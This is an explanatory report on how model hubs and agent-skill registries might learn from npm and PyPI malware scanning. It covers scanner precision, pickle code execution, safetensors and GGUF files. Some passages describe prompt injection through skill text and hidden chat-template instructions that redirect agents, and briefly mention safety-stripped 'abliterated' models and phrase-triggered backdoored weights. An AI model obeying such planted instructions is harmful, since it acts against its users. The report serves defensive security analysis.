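# What model and agent hubs can learn from package registries about unsafe uploads

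## Model hubs, skill registries and the ways an upload can do harm

A package registry is a public service from which developers install reusable code by name. Two of the best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index. A programmer who needs to resize photographs can type one short command to install a package, which is a bundle of code that a stranger wrote. Most packages depend on others, which the installer also fetches, so one command can install code from dozens of strangers. Almost anyone can open an account and publish. Attackers have abused that openness for more than a decade, and the registries have responded with scanners, stricter account requirements, naming rules and faster removal of harmful packages.

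Model hubs and skill registries are newer than package registries and just as open. A model hub hosts AI models, along with datasets and the code that loads them; the company Hugging Face runs the best-known one. A skill registry is a public catalogue of skills, which are sets of instructions for AI agents. The operators of both now face the problem of unsafe uploads, as npm and PyPI have for years, but their uploads differ from packages in ways that affect almost every defence.

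### What the newer services hold

Hugging Face, in its *Hub documentation*, describes its repositories as version-controlled folders built on Git, a tool programmers use to keep every past version of their files. A typical model repository holds a configuration file, a description page and the weights, which are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds. Some repositories also hold Python code that the user's machine has to run to load the model.

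An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and carries them out. An agent skill is a folder that tells an agent how to do a task. It contains written instructions, in a file named SKILL.md, and often scripts. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillProbe*, trace the format to an open specification that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. A skill loads in layers, so the model sees only as much as the current task requires. The agent reads the instructions, decides what to do, and then runs any scripts they point to.

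The agent host is the program that runs the agent and decides which files, commands and networks it can reach. ClawHub is the skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. The web company Vercel runs a larger catalogue, skills.sh. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* offers single-command installation for Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and at least a dozen other hosts. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party* that the same skill text can have different powers on different machines, because the host sets the limits.

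### The life of an upload

Suppose a developer has written a small library that turns invoices into spreadsheets. As its maintainer, she is entitled to publish new versions. She publishes from her own laptop or through an automated build that uses a publishing token, a secret string that lets a program publish in her name. At this stage, she can help stop bad uploads by keeping her account and token out of other people's hands, and the registry can refuse them. PyPI (2025) lists several registry checks from that year: it flags new projects whose names seem to imitate existing ones, rejects registrations from domains with a record of abuse, and blocks a class of malicious ZIP file.

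Next the registry lists the library, which gives it a page and a place in search results. On PyPI anybody can install a new version within minutes, usually before anyone but the maintainer has looked at it. The registry can still hold an upload back, rank it low or put a warning on its page. Skill registries rely on outside scanners for the warnings. According to *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), skills.sh displays reports from three of them (Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk), while ClawHub uses the combined output of three others in its publication review.

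When somebody then fetches the library, control passes to the user's side. The user or their installer program selects which version to take and how new a version to accept. An employer can require all installs to go through an internal mirror that holds only approved packages. Users get models and skills in much the same way, often through a script that specifies a model by name and downloads the current version.

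When the library runs, it normally has all the permissions of the person who started it. The registry can do nothing more at this stage. The only remaining safeguards are the operating system and, for a skill, the agent host, which can refuse a command or ask the user first.

If the library turns out to be harmful, someone has to notice and report it, such as a user, a security company or an academic scanning the registry for a study. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. Skills get much less visible feedback. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub's listings in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment. Stars and comments are a poor substitute for security reports, which users may send privately, but they are the feedback a newcomer can see before installing. ClawHub showed the text of comments in March but had stopped by June.

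Finally, the registry's administrators remove the library or quarantine it, a reversible state in which it stays on record but nobody can install it. The maintainer can also withdraw it. Removal prevents new installs but leaves existing copies on laptops, servers and mirrors. People also build new models from existing ones, and deleting the original model doesn't remove its descendants, which may have inherited its flaws. According to Hugging Face's autumn survey, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), more than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

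### Four kinds of unsafe upload

Uploads that a registry might want to take down fall into four cases that call for different responses, though people loosely call all of them "malicious".

Package registries have the most experience with code that runs on the user's machine and does something the user never agreed to. For example, a library for reading invoices might also search the disk for passwords and send them to a stranger. Nearly all the defences that npm and PyPI have built address this threat. They cover who may publish code, under what name, and what the code does when it runs. Model hubs face the same threat because some models come with loading code and some file formats can carry a program alongside the weights. Skill registries face it when a skill includes scripts.

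A second danger is written instructions that misdirect an agent. The text of a skill for summarising email, for example, could include an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address. The skill needs no code to do this, because the agent already has permission to read and send mail. Such attacks can work on capable models. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Schmotz and colleagues, *Skill-Inject* (2026), in which attacks through skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time. That figure is the top of a range, so it shows that the danger is real but is a poor guide to how often an ordinary attack would succeed against an ordinary agent.

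Plenty of unsafe uploads come from people who meant no harm. Gao and colleagues describe a skill called *voice-message*, which has an agent generate audio and send it through the workplace chat service Feishu. To do so, the skill passes an access token (in effect a password) to a script on the command line. Other programs on the same machine can often read command lines, and logs may store them, so the token can leak even though the skill itself steals nothing. Of four scanners whose reports Gao and colleagues collected, one rated the credential handling a high-severity risk and called for blocking the skill, and the other three let it pass. Guo and colleagues cite an audit of 31,132 skills by Liu and colleagues (2026), which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Skills that included scripts were about twice as likely to have one. Package registries have long treated honest mistakes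 separately from malware. The usual remedy for a mistake is a public advisory and a corrected version, and the package stays up.

The last case is specific to model hubs and involves weights that are dangerous because of the model's outputs or actions. The files themselves can pass a virus scan. An abliterated model, for example, is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that somebody has altered to stop it refusing harmful requests. On 28 October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included an abliterated version of a DeepSeek model with about 27,000 downloads, and an image model with "uncensored" in its name and about 2.2 million. The people who download such a model generally want what the label promises, and any harm falls on somebody else. Most package security, by contrast, assumes that the person installing the upload is the one to protect.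 Other weights do deceive the downloader, such as those of a model that behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input.

Real uploads mix these cases. A skill's description may promise one thing while its script does another, and Guo and colleagues argue that the agent has almost no way to notice because it relies on the description. Gao and colleagues examined 317 skills labelled as malicious in a benchmark and found that 85.5% operate in two or more ways, such as manipulating instructions and executing code. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because a language model did part of the labelling without human review, and the sample deliberately over-represents rare types of attack. Still, a registry that checks only scripts or only prose is likely to miss parts of many attacks.

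### How much there is to check

PyPI publishes the number of new uploads in a year. For the newer services, most of the available figures are totals on a given day. The crawl in *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models, counts public model repositories of any age, as does the live counter on Hugging Face's site.

| Service | What the figure counts | Date | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
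| PyPI | New projects | During 2025 | More than 130,000 | PyPI |
| PyPI | New files | During 2025 | More than 3.9 million | PyPI |
| Hugging Face | Public model repositories | 28 February 2026 | 2,669,509 | *Learning From the Best* |
| Hugging Face | Public model repositories | 28 October 2026 | 3,192,960 | Hugging Face |
| ClawHub | Listings | 20 March 2026 | 33,399 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | Listings | 22 June 2026 | 65,175 | Xiong and Zhang |
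| ClawHub | Listings | 14 July 2026 | 68,096 | Xiong and Zhang |
| skills.sh | Skills | 18 October 2026 | Over 1.3 million | Gao and colleagues |

PyPI's figures average roughly 360 new projects and 10,700 new files a day. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026. That is about 6,600 a day, though the total appears to include datasets and apps as well as models. Of the ClawHub listings visible in June, 63.25% dated from March and April alone, and the net gain had slowed to about 130 a day between late June and mid-July. ClawHub's totals also depend on how one counts. Gao and colleagues cite a May snapshot with over 67,000 public skills, more than Xiong and Zhang found in late June.

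No plausible number of reviewers could read every upload, but they might be able to read the ones people use. This looks fairly promising for models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reports from Hugging Face's summer survey that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. There were 2.96 million repositories at the time, so that 1.5% comes to about 44,000, which is still a large number, but a hub could examine them much more closely than the rest. Downloads of skills are less concentrated. On ClawHub, the most popular tenth of listings drew 46.93% of downloads, so if a registry gave special attention only to that tenth, more than half of all downloads would be of skills without that scrutiny. Download counts are an imperfect guide for both models and skills, because they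 include automated fetches and because an attacker targeting one victim needs only one download.

### Prose that an agent obeys, and a file that nobody can read

A package is code, which has properties that scanners and reviewers rely on. A reviewer can compare two versions line by line to see what changed. A program that opens a network connection must contain an instruction to do so, even if the author has disguised it.

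A skill is mostly prose that takes effect because an agent follows it. The instruction "send the log file to the support address" can be helpful or harmful, depending on the address, the log's contents and what the user wanted. Sensitive abilities are also too common to serve as a warning sign. Xiong and Zhang ran text-matching rules over 64,324 readable skills on ClawHub and found signs of shell commands (direct orders to the operating system) in 58.08% and of network access in 57.06%. The rules are loose, and can count a web address in the text as a sign of network access, so these figures show how many skills mention such abilities and probably overstate how many use them. But a registry that blocked every skill that mentions them would lose most of its catalogue. A skill's effect also varies with the model used, so a test with one agent is weak evidence about another.

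A model presents the opposite difficulty, because people can read the text around it but not the weights that determine what it does. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the most popular models on the Hub, has about 28 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they fill around 56 gigabytes. A hub can confirm that the file is identical to the one the maintainer published and that it contains only numbers and no program, but neither check reveals what the model will do. If a maintainer replaces the weights, a comparison shows that billions of numbers have changed. It does not show whether the model has become better at French or has learned to insert flaws into the code it writes. Someone has to run the model to find out, and that covers only the inputs the tester thought to try.

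## How package registries scan uploads, and why people still check the alerts

Package code is easier to inspect than model weights, yet registries have long relied on people to confirm what their scanners flag. Harmful and legitimate uses of the same function are hard for a scanner to distinguish. Because malware is rare among uploads, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

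### What each stage of a scan can see

Suppose an attacker uploads the password-stealing version of the invoice library. A thorough scan would unpack the upload, compare it with known malware, apply rules to the code, run it in isolation, analyze it with a language model and pass anything suspicious to a person. Not every registry runs all of these stages, and GitHub, which owns npm, has not published how its scanner works.

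Unpacking gives the scanner a list of files, the other packages the upload needs, and any install scripts, which run automatically during installation. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tested 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Of the malicious packages, 81.6% had an install script, compared with 2.2% of packages across npm in an earlier study they cite. A scanner that reads only the uploaded archive will miss harmful code kept elsewhere, such as in the project's source repository.

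The scanner can then compare the files with signatures, which are fingerprints or distinctive strings from known malware. A match is strong evidence of malware, but a modest change to the code can prevent one. Signatures are still useful because attackers often upload the same harmful code under dozens of names.

Rules cover more ground. They look for suspicious patterns in the code without running it, such as a command that starts another program. But harmless packages can contain the same patterns. A build tool has good reason to start other programs, and the line of code that does so may look just like an attacker's. Guo, Liu and colleagues call this the gap between capability and intent, and compare how two tools handle it. Packj, in its rules-only mode, flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive functions. It caught 98.69% of the malware but also flagged 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless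 packages. GuardDog requires more evidence, such as a path by which sensitive data reaches the network. It caught 89.92% of the malware and wrongly flagged roughly 2.5% of the harmless packages. However, it caught only 7% of the malware that assembles its code while running, because much of the relevant code doesn't exist yet when GuardDog scans the package.

Scanners that learn their rules from past examples can go out of date quickly. One such classifier's score fell from 87.15% on malware from 2021 to 39.49% on malware from 2023. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that the newer malware was simpler, which made it look more like ordinary packages.

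A sandbox is an isolated machine on which the scanner runs the package and records the files and network addresses it touches. This exposes disguised code only if the code acts during that run. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security*, an account of the self-spreading npm malware Shai-Hulud, describes harmful code that becomes active only in certain environments. Running a package also doesn't show whether it is meant to do harm. With its sandbox switched on, Packj caught 95.47% of the malware but still flagged 4,656 harmless packages.

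A language model can check whether a package's behaviour fits its stated purpose. For the invoice library, it can flag the search for passwords, since reading invoices does not require one. How well this works depends heavily on which parts of the package the model receives and what it has to compare them with.

A human reviewer checks the alerts last, and can look into the project's history or write to the maintainer. But reviewers mostly see what the earlier stages flagged, so they can correct false alarms much more easily than they can catch unsafe packages those stages missed.

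### Why a good scanner can be wrong most of the time

Sensitivity and precision describe how well a scanner performs. Sensitivity, which research papers usually call recall, is the share of malicious uploads that the scanner flags. Precision is the share of flagged uploads that are malicious. A false positive is a harmless upload that the scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless uploads that it flags. Precision depends on both the scanner and how common malware is among the uploads, which is easy to forget when reading test results.

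PyPI received about 10,700 files a day in 2025. If 5 of each day's files were malicious, and a scanner caught all 5 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other 10,695, it would raise about 107 false alarms. Only 5 of the 112 alerts would be real, a precision of about 4.5%. The table repeats the calculation for lower false-positive rates.

| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real finds a day | Precision |
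|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 5 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 11 | 5 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5 | 82% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 5 | 98% |

Five a day is a guess, but it seems about right. PyPI handled about 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or between 5 and 6 a day. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 2,800 over roughly the following conference year, or nearer 8 a day. Some reports are mistaken, some may cover several packages, and nobody knows how much malware goes unreported.

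The assumption of perfect sensitivity is generous. The RubyGems team, which runs the package registry for the Ruby language, reported in *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* (2025) that its own systems had detected 70–80% of removed packages. The true sensitivity is probably lower, since that figure leaves out malware that nobody has found. If the scanner in the example caught 4 of the 5 malicious packages, its precision at a 1% false-positive rate would drop to 3.6%.

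### What PyPI's administrators wanted from a scanner

PyPI introduced automated malware checks in February 2020, and its administrators switched them off two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers set out to learn why in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), which they published in 2023 under the title *Bad Snakes*.

Researchers interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and one academic. The sample is tiny, but fewer than ten people were directly involved in malware scanning at PyPI. One administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At the time, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases a week, and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. At one minute per alert, checking those 20 packages would take the full 20 minutes, leaving no time for false alarms.

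Vu and colleagues then tested PyPI's own checks and two other rule-based tools, Bandit4Mal and Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor. They ran each on 168 malicious packages, 1,430 popular ones and 986 chosen at random. The percentages below are the shares of packages that triggered at least one alert when the tool read every Python file.

| Tool | Malicious | Popular, presumed harmless | Random, presumed harmless |
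|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI malware checks | 85.7% | 94.2% | 67.8% |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | 85.1% | 96.6% | 77.2% |
| Bandit4Mal | 90.5% | 96.6% | 84.6% |

All three tools flagged popular packages more often than malware, probably because popular packages contain far more code that could match a rule. One popular package set off 124,267 alerts in OSS Detect Backdoor. The tools did better when they read only setup.py, a file that can run during installation. In that mode, PyPI's checks caught 58.9% of the malware and had the lowest false-positive rate in the study, 14.9% on random packages. At 20,000 releases a week, that rate would mean about 3,000 false alarms, or 50 hours of work at a minute each. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package did not solve the problem, because the tools then missed too much malware.

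PyPI's administrators considered even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% too high. Vu and colleagues put the acceptable limit at 0.001% for a scan after publication, and lower still for one that blocks publication. At 0.01%, 20,000 releases a week would produce only two false alarms, but the administrators had no time to spare and did not want alerts in the middle of the night. They also thought that much of the malware on PyPI hardly mattered, because almost nobody downloaded it. They would accept a scanner that missed many attacks as long as it caught the frequent, crude ones without wasting their time. PyPI left most of the scanning to outside researchers, who put up with the false alarms and reported the malware they confirmed.

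### Human review on npm, and a database that went without it

npm has a much larger owner and many more uploads. In *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub*, a post from April 2026, GitHub reported that npm received over 30,000 packages a day and that it scanned every version. It found malicious code in hundreds of new packages daily, and a person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted. GitHub explained that even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

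Precision depends heavily on the share of uploads that are malicious. If 300 of npm's 30,000 daily uploads were malicious, a scanner that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless uploads would have a precision of about 50%, compared with 4.5% for the same scanner in the PyPI example. The figure of 300 is only one reading of GitHub's "hundreds". OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* cites data from the security company Sonatype that put the number of malicious npm packages earlier in 2026 at around 46 per day, which would lower precision to 13%. Either way, about 300 harmless releases a day would be treated as malicious if nobody checked the alerts.

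A smaller version of this happened in May 2026 at OSV, a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages that many security tools consult automatically. On 23 May, OSV listed a new version of FastAPI, a popular Python web framework, as malicious. The evidence in the entry, *MAL-2026-4750* (2026), included an optional dependency that the documentation did not mention. FastAPI stayed on PyPI, but tools that trusted the database could still block it. OSV withdrew the entry almost three days later, along with 156 other false reports. All of them came from Amazon Inspector, an automated scanning service. According to daily.dev, a news site for developers, OSV had been importing Inspector's findings since October 2025 without human validation. Gooding points out in *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports After Automated False Positives* that false entries like these can break software builds and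 leave maintainers having to prove that their projects are clean.

### Scanning before or after publication

Until recently, registries usually published uploads immediately and scanned them afterwards. Developers expect to install a new version as soon as it appears, and some automated builds depend on this. Vu and colleagues concluded that a check before publication would have to finish within seconds. False alarms also do more harm before publication, because they block a release that may contain an urgent security fix, whereas a false alarm after publication takes up a minute of a reviewer's time. A registry that blocks releases also has to offer appeals and find people to hear them.

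If a registry publishes packages before scanning them, users can install malware until somebody removes it. On 28 July 2026, GitHub switched npm to scanning each new version before anyone can install it. npm then publishes the version, holds it for manual review or blocks it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). The delay is typically about five minutes and can reach 15 or more at busy times. A publisher whose package is blocked may be able to appeal.

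GitHub also asks for help in avoiding false positives. Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing a company's defences, look like malware to a scanner. Their maintainers must now declare this in the package and include a file that explains the legitimate use. In its policy on such packages, npm says the aim is to distinguish security tools from malware without manually reviewing every release. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will file the declaration, so the paperwork falls on honest people. That is true, but the declaration can still be useful if it lets reviewers clear honest cases quickly.

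OpenSourceMalware also sees a contradiction between GitHub's two announcements. In April, GitHub said a person confirmed every detection, but in July it said most packages would get through in five minutes. OpenSourceMalware concludes that GitHub must have automated the decision to block. That seems likely for clear cases, but people may still review the others, because npm can release unflagged packages in five minutes and hold doubtful ones for longer. Nobody outside GitHub can tell how many blocks a person reviews. The new system is hard to judge because GitHub has not published its false-positive rate, its sensitivity or a time limit for appeals.

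It is also unclear how much the system stops. Raj (2026), of the security company Endor Labs, reported that on 4 August, a week after the announcement, attackers published malicious versions of keyv and two other packages, which together had more than 500 million weekly downloads. GitHub had not given an exact start date for the scans, so the attack may have got past the new check or come before it was fully running. OpenSourceMalware expects a five-minute scan to catch crude malware but miss attacks that arrive in stages, because an early version can be harmless.

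Having a person clear every upload would take far more work. At one minute per file, PyPI's 10,700 daily files would take 178 hours, or about 22 people working eight hours every day of the year. Most packages would take far longer than a minute to read. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, helped by a handful of volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

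Automatic clearance takes much less work, but releases then depend on the scanner working properly. In August, a backlog of malware scans at Chainguard, a company that supplies open-source software to businesses, made some packages unavailable for hours, and the scanner wrongly blocked a few others (Chainguard, 2026). At a registry the size of npm, a similar backlog would hold up tens of thousands of releases a day.

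PyPI may move in the same direction as npm. In January 2026 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, announced a gift of $1.5 million over two years from Anthropic. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*, the plans include tools to review every upload automatically, whereas PyPI now mostly waits for reports. The plans do not specify whether those reviews would happen before or after publication.

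### How language models change the sum

Language models may be better at judging intent, but early results were hard to interpret. According to the *MOLOT System Card* (2026), Zahan and colleagues reported that their language-model scanner achieved 99% precision on 5,115 npm packages and a 97% F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity), which together imply a sensitivity of about 95%. Guo, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the scanner from its published description and measured a sensitivity of 44.41% on their own benchmark.

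They trace the drop to the scanner's design. The scanner prompts its model to challenge its own findings, and the model often rejected correct ones. It also reads at most 20 files per package, so it skipped some of the harmful code. A second scanner, IntelGuard, used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but first looked up similar examples in a library built from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks. It caught 93.82% of the malware with a precision of 98.24%. Performance evidently depends heavily on how a scanner uses its model, so the result for one language-model scanner is a poor guide to how another will do. Scanners with stronger models may well do better than either of these.

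IntelGuard's precision would be much lower on a real registry than on its benchmark. Nearly half the packages in the benchmark were malicious, and IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 harmless ones, about 1.5%. At that rate, PyPI's 10,700 daily files would produce about 158 false alarms alongside 4 or 5 real finds, for a precision of roughly 3%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the harmless packages in the benchmark were popular ones, which tend to set off more alerts than ordinary uploads. Even so, precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to how many of a reviewer's daily alerts will be real.

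Tests on live uploads are more informative, and their results are much better. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that examined all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. It flagged 144 packages, of which 113 were malicious, giving a precision of 78% and a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were users' test demos and 6 were pranks, including one that only displayed "Crazy Thursday" messages.

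*PyFEX* (2026) reports on a scanner that runs packages, explores the paths their code could take and gives a record of their behaviour to a language model. Over 90 days from August 2025, the scanner flagged 222 PyPI uploads, of which its developers confirmed 212 as malicious. That is a precision of 95%, with an average of one false alarm every nine days. In eight of the ten false alarms, the model described the package's behaviour correctly but entered the wrong verdict. A second automatic check might catch this kind of mistake.

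MalGuard's false-positive rate is still about five times the 0.01% that PyPI's administrators rejected in 2022, but it produces less than one false alarm a day, which even a small team could handle. The old objection is now much weaker against scanning after publication, though it still applies to blocking before publication, which would have held up the uploads of each of those 31 people. Neither trial can be used to calculate true sensitivity, because nobody knows how much malware the scanners missed.

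Cost has also become less of an obstacle. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the cost of checking 2,168 code repositories from $86.25 to $5.19. It finds sensitive operations, such as sending data or running commands, and gives the language model only the code that leads up to them. It then scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338 and found 564 previously unknown malicious ones. If a package file cost about the same to check as one of those repositories, PyPI could scan a day's uploads for around $30, which is less than a reviewer's time would cost.

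Sending less code can also improve the results. In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues gave a model entire repositories and found that a quarter were too long for it to read. Among the JavaScript samples that did fit, it missed 16.3% of the malware, compared with 2% when people had picked out the relevant code by hand. However, if the first step fails to select harmful code, the model never receives it. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of another tool that shortens code for a language model, counts any file the tool cannot process as one that the scanner passed as harmless. This is realistic because npm has far too many files for people to check the unprocessed ones.

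All these sensitivity figures come from a period when attackers had little reason to hide. Guo, Liu and colleagues found that 80.3% of the malicious packages in their benchmark used no evasion technique, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. npm has now introduced such scanning. Attackers whose packages are blocked will probably put more effort into disguising them, so scanners that did well on older malware may catch less of the newer malware.

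## Scanning model files

Hugging Face has to look for malware much as a package registry does, because many model files contain instructions as well as numbers, and some repositories hold programs beside the weights. Model hubs could avoid much of this problem, because weights are only numbers, and a program can read them from a file without running any code from it. npm and PyPI don't have that option, because people install packages for the code they contain.

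### How opening a model can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving an object to disk and loading it later. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, saves weights as pickle by default. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions import a function from an installed library and call it. A legitimate file might use them to rebuild a table of numbers, but a pickle can call almost any function on the machine, including Python functions that run text as a program. Someone who opens a malicious file may therefore run a stranger's code before even using the model.

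Several related Python formats have the same weakness. Keras, another library for building models, has a milder form of it in the Lambda layer, a custom processing step whose code is stored in the model file. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 model formats and rated five as open to code injection, four as partly open and six as safe, based on what was known at the time.

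Code can also sit in the repository as ordinary Python files. A new kind of model often needs loading code that Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for running models, doesn't yet include. The maintainer adds that code to the repository, and the model's configuration file points to it. Transformers is supposed to run it only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, which amounts to running a stranger's script. Datasets can come with loading scripts too. In 2024 these still ran by default, though Hugging Face planned to put them behind the same option.

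Leaving the option off protects the user only if the library enforces it correctly. In June, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported on a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model run code even with the option off. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) described three flaws with a similar effect in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models.

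People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files. A GGUF file holds the weights, a description of them and a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Elliott points out in *The Program You Never Read* (2026) that the template runs on every prompt and that almost nobody looks at it.

Most programs that open GGUF files run the template in a restricted engine that keeps it from reaching the operating system, but the template can still add text to the conversation. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that this text never appears in the chat window, though the model reads it. If the model is driving an agent that is allowed to run commands, a hidden instruction can be enough to do harm. A skill whose instructions misdirect an agent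 poses the same danger, but a model's user has less reason to expect the file to contain instructions.

Data can also be hidden in a GGUF file. The start of the file records where the weights begin and end, and the usual loaders ignore anything after them. An attacker can put an entire program there. Loading the model doesn't run it, so it is harmless until something else extracts and starts it.

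### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to store weights without executable code. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a short description of them, and it can't make the program that opens it import or call a function. According to Düzgün, the program also rejects any file that the declared arrays don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append code after the weights.

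These protections cover only the weights file, and a model repository usually holds several other files.

| Where the harmful content sits | When it takes effect | Does safetensors rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a pickle file | When a program opens the weights | Yes |
| Extra data after the weights | When something extracts and runs it | Yes |
| Custom loading code | During loading, normally only if the user allows it | No |
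| Chat template | At every prompt | No |
| A separate script in the repository | When the user runs it | No |
| Behaviour trained into the weights | When the model produces output | No |

Models with safetensors weights keep the chat template in a separate file, where an attacker can alter it just as easily. Scripts are a problem whatever format the weights are in. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of an OpenAI model, with more than 200,000 downloads, among the Hub's trending repositories. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that a malicious loader script beside the model files fetched a program that steals passwords.

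### Hugging Face's scanners in late 2026

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time the maintainer saves a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. One scan uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Another lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and checks them against lists of safe and unsafe imports.

Outside companies add their own scan results. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI describes a scanner that covers pickle, Keras and other formats, and JFrog supplies another. Since October 2025, file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal keeps copies, and HiddenLayer's *Hugging Face agent intrusion analysis* mentions that researchers with a subscription can still retrieve files that Hugging Face sent there, so they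 can study malware that they can no longer download from the Hub.

Hugging Face's documentation is out of date in places, so it is a little hard to tell what the site's scans cover. The page on pickle still describes safetensors as an experiment and says that ClamAV doesn't detect pickle exploits. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since announced that the scanner can detect dangerous code in common model formats, including PyTorch files.

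The Hub shows a badge beside each scanned file. For pickle files, it also lists the imports and highlights suspicious ones. If any file looks unsafe, a message warns visitors to the repository. Scanning can take a few minutes, and a new file has no badge in the meantime. A missing badge can also mean that the scan failed, and visitors can't tell from the page which is the case.

Hugging Face apparently leaves flagged files available for download. Its documentation describes badges and warnings but no block, and advises the repository's owner to remove the suspicious file. That advice helps only if the owner uploaded the malware by accident. To stop downloads, Hugging Face's staff have to disable the repository separately. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a small tag next to the file and concludes that people downloading models have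 little or no protection. Many of them never see the tag, because a script that fetches a model by name doesn't open the web page. By contrast, since July 2026 npm has held back doubtful versions until someone reviews them.

One reason to warn without blocking is that most warnings are probably wrong. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI had examined more than four million models by May 2026 and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3% of the models, far above the share that any study has confirmed as malicious. If Hugging Face blocked all 51,700, most of the models it took down would likely be harmless.

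JFrog designed its scanner to reduce this problem. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says that code inside weights is often innocent, and that the scanner analyses what the code would do before giving a verdict. JFrog advertises that its scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from other scanners on the Hub. This self-reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much malware the scanner misses.

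### Forbidden functions and unreadable files

Picklescan, one of the tools Hugging Face uses, marks a pickle file unsafe if it calls any function on a list of dangerous ones. But a pickle can call functions from any library on the user's machine, and some of these don't run commands themselves but pass their input to another function that does. To complete the list, someone would have to trace every function in every common library, and do it again whenever a library changed. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at the security company Checkmarx looked for and found functions that could run code but weren't on Picklescan's list. Hugging Face says that it doesn't audit Python packages and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

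The same kind of list also flags many harmless files. Hugging Face labels the common Python function getattr as unsafe because a program can use it to reach more dangerous functions. In their 2024 study, Zhao, Hou and colleagues found that getattr made up 91.2% of the risky calls they counted in models and dataset scripts. They inspected how the files used it and found no malicious use.

A list of permitted functions works better against unknown threats than a list of banned ones. Weights are tables of numbers, so a legitimate file needs only a few functions to rebuild them. A scanner can accept those and flag everything else, including functions that nobody has recognized as dangerous. Hugging Face's documentation proposes such a list as a possible improvement. It would cause some false alarms, since honest maintainers occasionally save unusual objects with their weights, but the list would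 be short enough for people to maintain. Recent versions of PyTorch apply a similar restriction when they open a file, which protects users even if the Hub's scanner misses something.

A second weakness is that the scanner and the program that loads the model are different pieces of software and can handle the same file differently. ReversingLabs found that this happens with damaged pickle files. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, ReversingLabs researcher Zanki explains that Picklescan first checked that the whole file was valid and only then looked for dangerous calls. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first. If a file is damaged partway through, the scanner may stop before looking for dangerous calls, while Python runs everything before the damage and only then reports an error. A cautious scanner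 would therefore treat a file it can't read as unsafe.

### What researchers have found on the Hub

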